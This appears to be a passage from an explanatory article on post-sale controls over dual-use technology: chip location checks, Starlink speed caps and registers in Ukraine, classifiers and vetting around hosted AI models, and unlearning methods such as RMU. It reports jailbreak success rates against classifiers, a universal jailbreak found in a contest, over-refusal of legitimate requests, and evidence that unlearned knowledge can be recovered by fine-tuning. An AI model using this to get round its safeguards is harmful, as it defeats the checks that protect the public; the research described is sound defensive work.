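If the act became law in December 2026 with these deadlines, the basic checks could start as late as December 2027 and any stronger ones as late as December 2030. The 2025 version gave the department only 180 days for the basic checks. Rehman suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines.

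The act lets the department choose a method, such as pings, periodic audits of the buyer's site or statements by the company. This could weaken the act considerably, because CSET found that only pings and physical inspections were good enough. Inspections can also fail if the owner knows when to expect them. Rehman, who has no legal training, notes that the text specifies "periodic" audits but does not require surprise visits, which nuclear inspectors use so that nobody can move the evidence in time.

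The bill would not make chips stop working in the wrong country. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the 2025 text included a disclaimer covering kill switches, which disable a chip remotely, and geofencing, which limits where it works. The disclaimer makes the act easier for foreign customers to accept and protects honest owners from having a data centre shut down because of a slow network. But it also leaves a diverted chip useful to whoever has it, because the chip can keep computing without any service from Nvidia. SpaceX, by contrast, can disconnect an unregistered Starlink terminal.

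The act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for it and related bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed to attach the act and two other chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but as of 4 December it had not passed this one or released the final text, so the deadlines and the disclaimer could still change.

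One of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Such a ban would make location checks more important, because smuggling becomes more profitable when there is no legal supply. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

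### Who is using the chip, and for what

Even a perfect location check can miss the use that worries officials most. A chip in a Malaysian data centre can answer every ping on time while a customer in Shanghai uses it over the internet to train a model. The customer gets most of the benefits of owning the chip without smuggling anything. Tang and Tran consider remote access one of the easiest routes now open to companies that cannot buy the chips. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip's location means little without context, and also doubts that tracking is feasible on a large scale. Nvidia's tool has weakened the objection about feasibility but not the one about context.

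Pings address only where the chip is. IAPS separates this from who is using the chip and what they are using it for, which a regulator might also want to verify.

Identifying users mostly requires paperwork. Data centres that already exceed the November 2026 limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to comply. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes a report that Nvidia now asks neoclouds who their customers are, and how much capacity each needs, before it allocates any chips. Nvidia has not published this requirement and declined to comment.

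A customer list is useful if the names on it are genuine. Shell companies can rent chips as well as buy them, and customs officers have no shipment to inspect when chips are rented. A shop that sells a drone may never see the buyer again, but the neocloud has a continuing relationship with its customers, so it can check who pays the bills and notice if a small design studio suddenly rents 5,000 chips. Foster wants to go further and plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips. The system would check the licence before a chip could connect.

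Verifying what a chip computes is much harder, and most proposals are still at the research stage. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed one of the best-known schemes in 2023. A chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of a model's weights while training it, and the developer would keep a full record of the training, including the data and the intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors could later take the fingerprints from a sample of chips, repeat short stretches of the training on their own computers and check that the results matched. A developer that had trained a larger model than it declared would struggle to produce a record that fitted the fingerprints.

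The scheme is clever because inspectors would need to repeat only a small part of the training. But it was designed to enforce rules about large training runs, and it provides much less information about how people use a finished model. Inspectors would also need either access to the developer's data and weights, which are among its most valuable secrets, or a trusted way to check them without seeing them.

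Another approach is to infer the type of work from outside, by measuring the chips' network traffic and power use. Both may differ between training and serving customers, because thousands of chips training one model constantly exchange results, while chips answering separate customers exchange less data. This would reveal less about the customer's work, but programmers could disguise a calculation, as some did with Nvidia's mining limiter.

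*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists the problems researchers must solve before governments could rely on checks built into chips. The hardware would have to withstand tampering by well-funded opponents, possibly including states. It would also have to protect the owner's trade secrets and work with many different chips and ways of connecting them. Its effects on cost and speed need more study.

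Even if these problems were solved, inspectors would still have to infer purpose from other evidence. They might establish the size of a customer's language model and the text it was trained on, but they would need to know who was paying for it to find out whether it was meant for a shop or an army.

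## Control through a service the supplier runs

A smuggled chip keeps working because it needs nothing more from Nvidia. Other products are useless without a service the supplier runs. A Starlink dish needs SpaceX's satellites, and a customer of a hosted AI model has only an account on someone else's servers. The supplier can set a limit after the sale, change it overnight or withdraw the service, and the customer has no copy of the limiting software to alter. The supplier also learns more than the maker of a stand-alone device, since every connection or request passes through its network. It can find out where a dish is or what a user has asked, but it still has to guess the user's purpose.

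### Where Starlink works

Starlink provides internet access through thousands of satellites in low orbit. The network needs the approximate location of each dish, or terminal, to serve it, and it identifies the terminal before carrying its data. SpaceX can therefore refuse service based on location, speed or user without adding any sensors.

SpaceX first restricted Starlink by location, switching it on in Ukraine in February 2022 but not in Russian-occupied Crimea. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, later said that Ukraine had asked in September 2022 for coverage as far as Sevastopol, apparently to attack the Russian fleet there. He said he refused because agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in "a major act of war". In 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had also ordered coverage cut in autumn 2022 in areas Ukraine was trying to retake, including part of the Kherson region. SpaceX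 called the report inaccurate.

A geographic limit on a service goes out of date when the front moves. In October 2022, Ukrainian soldiers complained of losing their Starlink connection as they advanced into territory Russia had held. The American government also has a say in where Starlink works. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump's Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*, Ukraine's defence ministry asked Washington for permission and more than $1 billion to use Starlink for defence over Russia.

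### Russian drones with Starlink terminals

Starlink has never officially been on sale in Russia, but reports emerged in 2024 that Russian troops in occupied Ukraine were using terminals imported through other countries (Kolomychenko, 2026, *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*). The troops first used the terminals mainly for internet access at the front, but by the end of 2025 they were attaching them to drones.

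One of these drones, the Molniya, is cheap, made partly of plywood and foam, and has an average range of about 30 km. With Starlink, Russian pilots could steer it by live video to trucks on a highway up to 100 km behind the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026). The link was also hard to jam. SpaceX could not block these drones by location, because they were flying over land where Ukrainians relied on the same service.

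It is less clear which attacks used Starlink. *Ukraine Responds to Russia's Starlink Use* (Lapaiev, 2026) cites evidence that Starlink may have guided the drones that hit a passenger train on 27 January and a miners' bus on 1 February. The bus attack killed 12 people. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian defence adviser cited by the Institute for the Study of War, attributed the bus attack to a different radio system and was unsure about the train attack.

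Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said on 29 January that his team had contacted SpaceX. Within days, terminals in Ukraine lost their connection when they moved too fast. SpaceX did not publish the threshold. The Record's *Ukraine tightens controls on Starlink terminals to counter Russian drones* gives a preliminary figure of about 75 km/h, and Kolomychenko gives 90 km/h. The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions* quotes a range of 75 to 90 km/h, just below the cruising speed of the Russian drones.

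Speed is a useful proxy because a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay in the air, so a Russian pilot who slowed down to keep the connection would risk losing the aircraft. However, cars, ambulances and trains can also easily exceed 75 km/h. Many Ukrainian drones kept their connection because they had access to Starshield, SpaceX's military service, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026).

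### The register of approved terminals

The speed cap was a stopgap. On 2 February, Fedorov announced that the government had approved a whitelist and that SpaceX would disconnect every terminal in Ukraine that was not on it. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Countering russian drones* explains how to register. Military units submit their terminals through the army's own software, and businesses apply through a government website. Civilians have to go to a local office with an identity document, a taxpayer number and, if they own more than one terminal, all of their terminals.

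The register shows whose terminal it is, but not what the terminal is used for. An approved terminal can connect a school, a headquarters or a drone carrying explosives, and SpaceX would provide the same service to all of them. That suited Ukraine, which wanted to exclude an enemy army without restricting its own. A user register works well when the supplier can treat everyone on one side as legitimate, as with the presidential codes on nuclear weapons, but it would be much less useful for telling a roofer from a smuggler.

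The ministry initially kept a speed limit even for approved terminals. It wrote that they would work only when stationary or moving slowly, although it promised verified users service "without restrictions" on the same page. A source in the armed forces told the news site Ukrainska Pravda that by October, ordinary terminals on Ukrainian drones were working at up to 160 km/h.

The first batch covered terminals that owners had submitted by the end of 3 February. Other owners had to wait up to 48 hours after applying, and SpaceX had already started disconnecting terminals. A Ukrainian soldier told Politico that some of the army's unregistered terminals had stopped working. Civilians queued early in the morning at offices that Russian attacks had left without mains power. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *How to complete Starlink verification* acknowledged these problems and said that owners had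 no way to check whether a terminal was on the list. When asked how to appeal against a wrongful block, the ministry said this was a security matter and it would give details later.

There is no public count of how many legitimate users lost service or for how long. Even the number of terminals is uncertain. Officials cited by The Record put it at more than 50,000, while Kolomychenko writes that Ukraine's military alone has acquired hundreds of thousands. A two-day delay that would inconvenience a café could be fatal for a unit under attack.

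### What the block did to the Russian army

Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian official, said that the Russians had "a disaster" and that their command of troops had collapsed. The Ukrainian government's communications centre said that Russian assaults had stopped and the situation was close to critical. A pro-Ukrainian partisan group claimed that, because of the breakdown, Russian forces had fired on and killed one of their own assault groups of 12. The War Zone could not verify this claim.

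These claims came from one side in a war, but Russian commentators also complained. A Moscow politician described "a hellish mess", and a well-known military blogger said troops were urgently trying to set up a replacement. The commentators had some reason to exaggerate too, since many of them wanted the Kremlin to build its own system, but they had little to gain by inventing a Ukrainian success.

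Independent analysts found a smaller effect. The Institute for the Study of War, relying partly on Ukrainian officers, judged on 23 February that the block was already reducing Russia's ability to hit supply lines far behind the front but was unlikely to end the campaign against them. It also noted that Rubikon, an elite Russian drone unit, had stopped giving detailed locations for its strikes after 4 February, which suggests that it had fewer distant hits to publicise. Kolomychenko expected slower communication and worse coordination but no collapse of command, because Russian troops still had military radios and fibre-optic cables.

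Russia adapted partly by attacking in other ways. A Ukrainian spokesman reported fewer strikes by piloted drones around Zaporizhzhia after the block, but more glide bombs. Russian soldiers also tried to reactivate smuggled terminals, though it is not publicly known how many succeeded. The institute expected a technical replacement to take at least half a year. According to *Russia is building Starlink no foreign company can switch off* (Katola, 2026), Russia was still building its own satellite network, Rassvet, in October, and Ukraine had identified 49 companies behind it. The block therefore seems to have hurt Russia for months, a good result for a measure that SpaceX and Ukraine introduced in about a week.

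### The cap on Ukraine's own drones

On the morning of 14 October 2026, Ukrainian drones using Starshield began to lose their connection in flight. The military had received no warning and several missions failed, Beskrestnov said in Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026). The threshold then moved repeatedly:

| Date in 2026 | Reported limit on Ukraine's Starshield terminals |
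|---|---|
| 14 October | About 160 km/h |
| 15 October | 60–80 km/h |
| 16 October | Higher again |
| 24 October | Lifted, with stable connections above 400 km/h |
| 12 November | About 160 km/h |

The figures come from Ukrainian officials and press reports, which differ slightly about the first two days. *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* (Zoria, 2026) reports the return of the cap in November.

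The source of the order is disputed. Two American officials and a Western official told Reuters that it came from inside the White House (Banco and Slattery, 2026, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*). Washington was then pressing Ukraine to stop its attacks on Russian oil refineries, which President Trump blamed for high fuel prices before the midterm elections. A senior American official replied that the president had made no such request. The secretaries of state and defence denied any involvement by the administration, but the vice president hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk (Blann and Morton, 2026, *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown*).

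Musk said that the government owns and controls Starshield and decides its limits. But on 24 October he also accused Ukraine of using ordinary Starlink for "offensive drone strikes to kill people" and said that SpaceX had closed this loophole the week before. He described the commercial service as open to "civilian or defensive use", but the written terms are stricter and state that it is not meant for offensive or defensive weapons (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*). An interceptor drone that protects a power station would seem to be allowed under Musk's description but not under the written terms.

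The speed cap hindered interceptors more than many attack drones. In January, speed had distinguished Russian drones from most legitimate users. By the autumn, Russia was attacking Ukraine's power grid with jet-powered drones, which only fast interceptors can catch. President Zelensky said interceptors lost their connection above 160 km/h and that jet-powered drones were reaching electrical substations as a result. A Ukrainian corps commander told local media that the October changes had affected military operations only briefly and had done more harm to civilians. If the cap was meant to protect Russian refineries, speed was a poor way to identify the drones that threatened them.

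In mid-November, Zelensky said SpaceX had denied imposing any restriction and blamed a technical fault, an explanation he did not believe. Two soldiers told Cook that the cap was still in place (*The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, 2026). Users of a remote service can measure how it affects them, but they may be unable to establish who changed it, or whether anyone did.

### Screening requests to a hosted AI model

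The supplier of a hosted AI model has similar powers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including checking who customers are, watching for misuse, enforcing rules and correcting a model after release. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users excessively, and restored the previous version. OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

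The supplier of a hosted model can also put filters around it. The most common kind is a classifier, an AI model trained to sort text into categories, such as harmless and dangerous. Customers of a hosted model have no access to the filter, whereas people who run an open-weight model can leave it out.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published unusually detailed figures for its filters. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from early 2025, describes the first version. Anthropic's researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they called a constitution. It might allow questions about common household chemicals but forbid instructions for making a chemical weapon. A language model then generated many examples of each kind, in different languages and styles, and the researchers used these to train two classifiers. One checks the user's request, and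 the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

The researchers tested the system with 10,000 artificial jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get forbidden answers out of a model. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In a public contest that February, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to defeat the system. Four got through all eight levels, and one found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that worked on every question.

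In January 2026, Anthropic described a version that needs less computation. A very small detector examines every exchange using internal activity the model has already computed. If the detector finds something suspicious, it passes the exchange to a larger classifier that reads the question and the answer together. The small detector can raise many false alarms because each one only leads to a second check. In about 1,700 hours of testing, outside experts found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

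| | 2025 version | January 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests refused because of the classifiers | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| The same, per million requests | 3,800 | 500 |
| Extra computing needed | 23.7% | About 1% |

The 2025 refusal figure is uncertain because it is based on about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Both rates are low, but if fewer than one request in 2,000 is dangerous, most of the users stopped by even the newer system will be legitimate (see the false-alarm calculation for rare hostile uses). A biologist whose work is close to a forbidden topic will also meet far more refusals than the average user.

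The classifiers work as well as they do partly because Anthropic aimed them at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Few people have a good reason to ask for detailed instructions for these weapons, so the topic of a request is a fairly good sign of danger, though it would be a very poor one for phishing emails.

### When attackers and defenders ask the same question

Computer security is a harder case. An engineer might give a model the code of a web server and ask it to find a flaw and write a short program proving that the flaw is real. This is ordinary defensive work, since companies often have thousands of reported flaws to fix and need to know which ones matter. An attacker wants the same flaw and the same program, and can ask for them in the same words. The code is little help in telling the two apart, because much software is open source and anyone may read it. Their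 uses differ only after the model has answered, when the engineer reports the flaw and the attacker breaks into someone's server.

No classifier can separate two identical requests by reading them. A supplier can refuse both, answer both or find out who is asking.

Anthropic restricted access by customer in April 2026, when it decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools. The first partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic extended access to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

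OpenAI's programme for security professionals, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 and is open to more people. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can apply on behalf of their security teams. In April, OpenAI offered users who had passed further checks a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests.

The programme limited to a short list of large organisations is easy to supervise, but it leaves out many small ones, as well as the volunteers who maintain software that large companies depend on. OpenAI's wider programme can reach those volunteers, but it also gives more impostors a chance to apply. Neither supplier can tell from its vetting what an approved person will do with an answer, so, as with Ukraine's register of terminals, each is judging users and hoping they will use the service as intended.

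Vetting makes misuse easier to trace because the supplier knows the customer's name and employer. This may deter an employee tempted to sell a flaw, but probably not a foreign intelligence service that has stolen an employee's password.

Suppliers can also send a suspicious request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the general public in June 2026, its safeguards did this with some requests. OpenAI had done something similar with suspicious security requests in February. If the classifier wrongly flags a student's request, the student still gets an answer. A false alarm therefore does less harm than a refusal would, and the supplier can make the classifier more cautious. An attacker also gets an answer, but from a model without the abilities that made the stronger one dangerous. This works only while the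 weaker model is much less capable at the task. It also frustrates an honest engineer who has paid for the stronger model and needs it to find a difficult flaw.

### Limits written into a contract

A contract can explicitly forbid a purpose, which no classifier or speed cap can do. But contracts are hard to enforce, as a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department showed.

In July 2025, Anthropic signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department, and the military was using Claude on classified networks. Anthropic's terms excluded using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its two exceptions.

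Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out its reasons in a statement on 26 February. He argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons. He also said that the government could already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, on a massive scale. He thought the law had not caught up with this kind of surveillance. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that as far as Anthropic knew, the exceptions had not hindered any mission.

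The department replied that it had no interest in either use. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons operating without human involvement. The department objected to letting a company dictate how it made operational decisions. Officials argued that a commander should not have to wonder during an operation whether a supplier would approve.

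If both statements were sincere, the parties disagreed mainly about who should decide in a doubtful case and whether existing law was enough, and very little about what the military should do with Claude. The department's point about commanders is serious, and Ukraine's drone pilots would recognise it. Amodei's point about purchased data is also strong, because restricting the military to "lawful" use is a weak limit where the law has gaps.

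On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. That label is meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

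The lawsuits also showed that Anthropic had little technical control to back up the contract. The government argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. An Anthropic executive told the court that the company could do neither once Claude was running on the military's classified systems, and could not see what users there were asking. Someone else hosted the model there, so although Anthropic could forbid a purpose in the contract, it would have had to rely on the customer to report a breach.

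OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. It accepted the wording about lawful uses, but said that it would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety filters and involve security-cleared staff. OpenAI argued that this gave better protection than written exceptions alone. The filters would give it more to act on, but they would have difficulty telling acceptable uses from unacceptable ones, because a request to match names against addresses looks much the same whether the list contains suspected spies or people who attended a protest.

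### Keeping some control when the model leaves the server

Some customers can't or won't send their data to a supplier, and others want to run a model on their own machines. Casper and colleagues discuss ways for a developer to serve these customers while keeping part of its control. They suggest these mainly as intermediate steps that let a developer watch how people use a model before deciding whether to publish all of its weights.

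A split model runs partly on the customer's computer and partly on the developer's server. Language models consist of many layers of calculation, each of which works on the results of the one before. The developer can give the customer most of the layers and keep the rest. The customer's computer runs its layers and sends the intermediate results to the server, which runs the others. The customer's copy is incomplete without the server, so the developer can still measure each customer's use or cut a customer off. The developer can't necessarily read the requests, because the server receives long lists of numbers instead of text.

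Splitting makes the model slower, because each word or fragment of a word it writes has to pass through every layer, including those on the developer's server. If the trip to the server and back adds 50 milliseconds, an answer of 1,000 fragments takes 50 seconds longer. The developer could reduce the relative delay by doing more of the work on its own server, but then the customer gains less from having a local copy.

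Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Casper and colleagues report that this was easy in research on small models with a small private portion. Nobody has established how much of a large model a developer would have to keep back to make reconstruction too expensive.

A hardware-locked model runs only on particular secure chips. The chip and the model verify each other before the model runs, so a stolen copy should be useless on an ordinary computer. This resembles the authentication chips in DJI's payloads, except that a model can't run without a processor, while a grenade needs nothing from the drone. Because the lock identifies only the machine, it would stop a thief from running the model elsewhere but wouldn't stop an approved customer from using it to plan a burglary. It also requires specialised hardware that small developers may not be able to afford, and Casper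 and colleagues expect it to be useful only in niche applications, if at all.

They are also doubtful about homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. A developer could publish an encrypted model and keep the only means of encrypting requests for it. Customers would then need the developer's permission for every request, even though they ran the model on their own computers. Existing methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but gpt-oss-120b has more than a thousand times as many.

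### Depending on someone else's judgement

All of this control depends on the judgement of whoever runs the service, and the people affected may have little influence over it. In the October post about the loophole, Musk wrote that Ukraine's front line would collapse immediately if SpaceX turned Starlink off. He added that this was a statement of fact and "NOT a threat" (quoted in Kelty, 2026, *Elon Musk admits closing Starlink 'loophole' in rant against 'warmongers'*). Such dependence is fairly alarming for Ukraine even if he meant no threat. SpaceX's ability to impose a speed cap within days helped the country in January and harmed it in October.

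A government can overrule a company, which gives some protection against a capricious owner. But the reports about the White House suggest that government control can be just as sudden, and in this case it came with less explanation. Ukraine had no contract it could enforce in public and no regulator to complain to. It regained full speed through diplomacy, but kept it for less than three weeks.

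Published rules, advance notice and a working appeals process would reduce these problems without giving up control. Ukraine's own register had none of these at first, although the emergency was a reasonable excuse for the first few days. AI companies publish their usage policies, but a user whose request a classifier blocks usually can't find out which rule it broke, partly because a detailed explanation would also help people trying to evade the classifier.

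Customers who fear losing a service look for another one. Tucker and Lawrence (2026), in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*, report that Musk's limits on Starlink have led militaries to look for alternatives. If they succeed, SpaceX and Washington will have less control over the next war. But satellite networks take years to build, so a supplier can restrict its service several times before customers are able to switch.

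Hosted AI models are easier to replace. The Defense Department had a new supplier within hours of breaking with Anthropic, so Anthropic's refusal lost it a customer but did not keep the military from using AI. Competition protects customers from one company's bad judgement, but it lets them do whatever the most permissive supplier with a good enough model allows. Users can also turn to open-weight models, which nobody can switch off. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that these lag the best closed models by 6 to 12 months, so even if every hosted supplier refused a request, a user might have to wait less than a year for an open-weight model that could handle it.

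## Unlearning: removing knowledge from a trained model

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out its filters, so researchers have tried to build the limit into the model itself. Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model. If it worked perfectly, the model could still explain ordinary biology but would no longer contain instructions for a weapon, so nobody could get them out of it.

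Most developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests. This changes how a model responds but leaves its knowledge in place, so a jailbreak that gets past the refusal can get the full answer. An unlearned model should be unable to give that answer, whatever the prompt. In practice, the advantage over refusal training has been smaller, because most unlearning methods have hidden knowledge instead of removing it.

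The idea of unlearning comes from privacy law. When a person asks a company to delete their data, the company may already have trained a model on it, and retraining the model from scratch without it would be very expensive. Unlearning began as a cheaper approximation of that retraining. A company handling such a request knows which records to remove, but nobody has a complete list of the sentences from which a model learned virology. To remove a whole subject, a developer has to work from samples and hope that the model also loses the knowledge they don't cover.

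### How RMU works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the best-known method for removing hazardous knowledge, along with a test to evaluate it. The test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Public questions about building weapons would help people who want to build them, so the experts who wrote the test asked about related knowledge and removed anything sensitive. They kept 122 sensitive biology questions private. A model's scores on these were similar to its scores on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable proxy.

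RMU needs some text for the model to forget and some for it to retain. The forget text came from research papers for biology and from the code-sharing site GitHub for computer security. The retain text came from Wikipedia.

As a language model reads, each of its layers turns every token (a word or fragment of a word) into a long list of numbers called activations. RMU trains the model to disturb the activations at one chosen layer when it reads the forget text, and to preserve them when it reads the retain text. The training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from this goal:

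- forget loss = average of ‖*M*<sub>updated</sub>(*t*) − *c***u**‖² over the tokens in the forget text
- retain loss = average of ‖*M*<sub>updated</sub>(*t*) − *M*<sub>frozen</sub>(*t*)‖² over the tokens in the retain text
- total loss = forget loss + *α* × retain loss

The symbols have these meanings:

- *t* is a token.
- *M*<sub>updated</sub>(*t*) is the list of activations for that token in the model that is undergoing training.
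- *M*<sub>frozen</sub>(*t*) is the corresponding list in an untouched copy of the original model.
- **u** is a random list of numbers with a total length of 1, which stays the same throughout the training.
- *c* sets the size of the target, *c***u**.
- ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two lists: subtract one from the other, square each difference and add up the results.
- *α* sets how much preserving matters compared with forgetting.

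Suppose the layer produced only two numbers for each token and the target was (6, 8). A token in the forget text with activations of (1, 2) would have a squared distance from the target of 5² + 6² = 61, so training would push it strongly towards the target. If a token in the retain text drifted from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1), the squared distance it moved would be only 0.01. But Li and colleagues set *α* to 1,200 for their smallest model, which would make the penalty 12.

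If the training succeeds, the hazardous tokens all end up near the same target, so the later layers have little information to distinguish them. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that this lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers.

### What RMU removed

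Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open-weight models. They left out chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the models' general abilities. They measured that damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. Someone guessing would get 25% on either test.

| Model | Hazardous biology, before → after | Computer attacks, before → after | General knowledge, before → after |
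|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

These were very good results for 2024. Of three older methods, the one that most reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions still left it at 43.8%, and it lowered the model's general knowledge score by nearly seven points.

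However, the small drop in general knowledge hides large losses in the subjects closest to the forgotten ones. Yi-34B's score fell from 57.2% to 22.3% in virology, slightly below guessing, and from 84% to 46% in computer security. If all 57 subjects count equally, even a 35-point loss in one lowers the average by only about 0.6 points. A virologist or a network engineer would notice the damage, but most other users would not.

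### Hidden or removed

A low score can mean that a model doesn't contain the information needed to answer, or that it still contains the information but is prevented from outputting it. RMU gave reason to suspect the second, because it changes the weights of only three layers.

Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge in several ways. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the answer from a model's activations, and these did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated search for jailbreaks on one biology question and one security question. The search jailbroke the original Yi-34B within 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500.

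Less encouragingly, when the researchers fine-tuned an unlearned model on the computer-security forget text, its score recovered. They conceded that RMU perhaps "obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They had designed it for hosted models, where a supplier that sells fine-tuning can apply RMU after the customer's training and before the model goes into use. That is a reasonable answer for hosted models, but it doesn't help with open-weight ones.

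The fine-tuning result was also ambiguous, because training a model on the forgotten material might either uncover the old knowledge or teach it again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, started with a stricter definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. A model has truly lost this fact only if its weights would be the same, apart from chance variation in training, had the correct year been 1949. In symbols, if *Y* is the correct answer, *θ* the original weights and *U*(*θ*) the weights after unlearning, then

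*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much someone could learn about the answer by examining the weights. Nobody can check this directly for a large model, since it would require training the model again in imaginary worlds with different facts. Deeb and Roger therefore devised a test to estimate it.

### Testing whether other facts come back

Their test uses nearly unrelated facts, such as the year Juan Carlos became King of Spain and the year Pac-Man came out. The researchers make a model unlearn all the facts, train it again on four-fifths of them, and test it on the remaining fifth. Learning when Pac-Man came out can't teach a model when Juan Carlos became king, so if it can answer that question again, the knowledge must still have been in the weights, and the training must have undone whatever was hiding it.

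They report the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For example, if the original model gets 70% of the held-out questions right and the unlearned model gets 63%, the recovery rate is 90%. A model that had lost all the tested knowledge would still get about 25% right by guessing, so its recovery rate would be about 36%, not zero.

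Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. They tested RMU and two other unlearning methods on historical dates, MMLU questions, and 785 WMDP questions chosen to overlap as little as possible. The recovery rate was at least 88% whenever unlearning had done little damage to the model's other knowledge. Even when they strengthened RMU on the historical dates until the model's accuracy on the knowledge it was supposed to keep fell to 25%, most of the forgotten dates still came back.

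The results were different for facts the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birthdays, taught these to the model by fine-tuning, and then made it unlearn them. RMU again mostly hid the facts, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%, about what guessing would give. An earlier draft mistakenly reported recovery here too, because some of the invented names appeared twice with different birthdays. The corrected result suggests that tests which teach a model facts and then remove them may overstate how well unlearning removes what the model learned in its original training.

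The test is better at detecting hidden knowledge than at proving that knowledge has been removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. The test is also unsuitable for skills such as programming, because nobody can divide a skill into unrelated pieces.

Later studies have mostly agreed with Deeb and Roger. *BLUR* (2025), a set of harder tests for unlearning, examined three methods. For every method, further training brought the models' answers closer to those they had given before unlearning, even when the training text had little to do with the forgotten subject. Closely related text had a larger effect, although some of that effect could be new learning.

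### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked whether training a model to behave as if it had never learned something is enough to remove the knowledge. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and a second on English alone to serve as the ideal, since it had never learned Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical.

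When Lee and colleagues trained both models on Korean text, the former bilingual model learned the language much faster. Its knowledge of Korean had remained in the weights even though its outputs no longer showed it, so questioning the models alone could not have told them apart. The researchers got the same result with arithmetic, where the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

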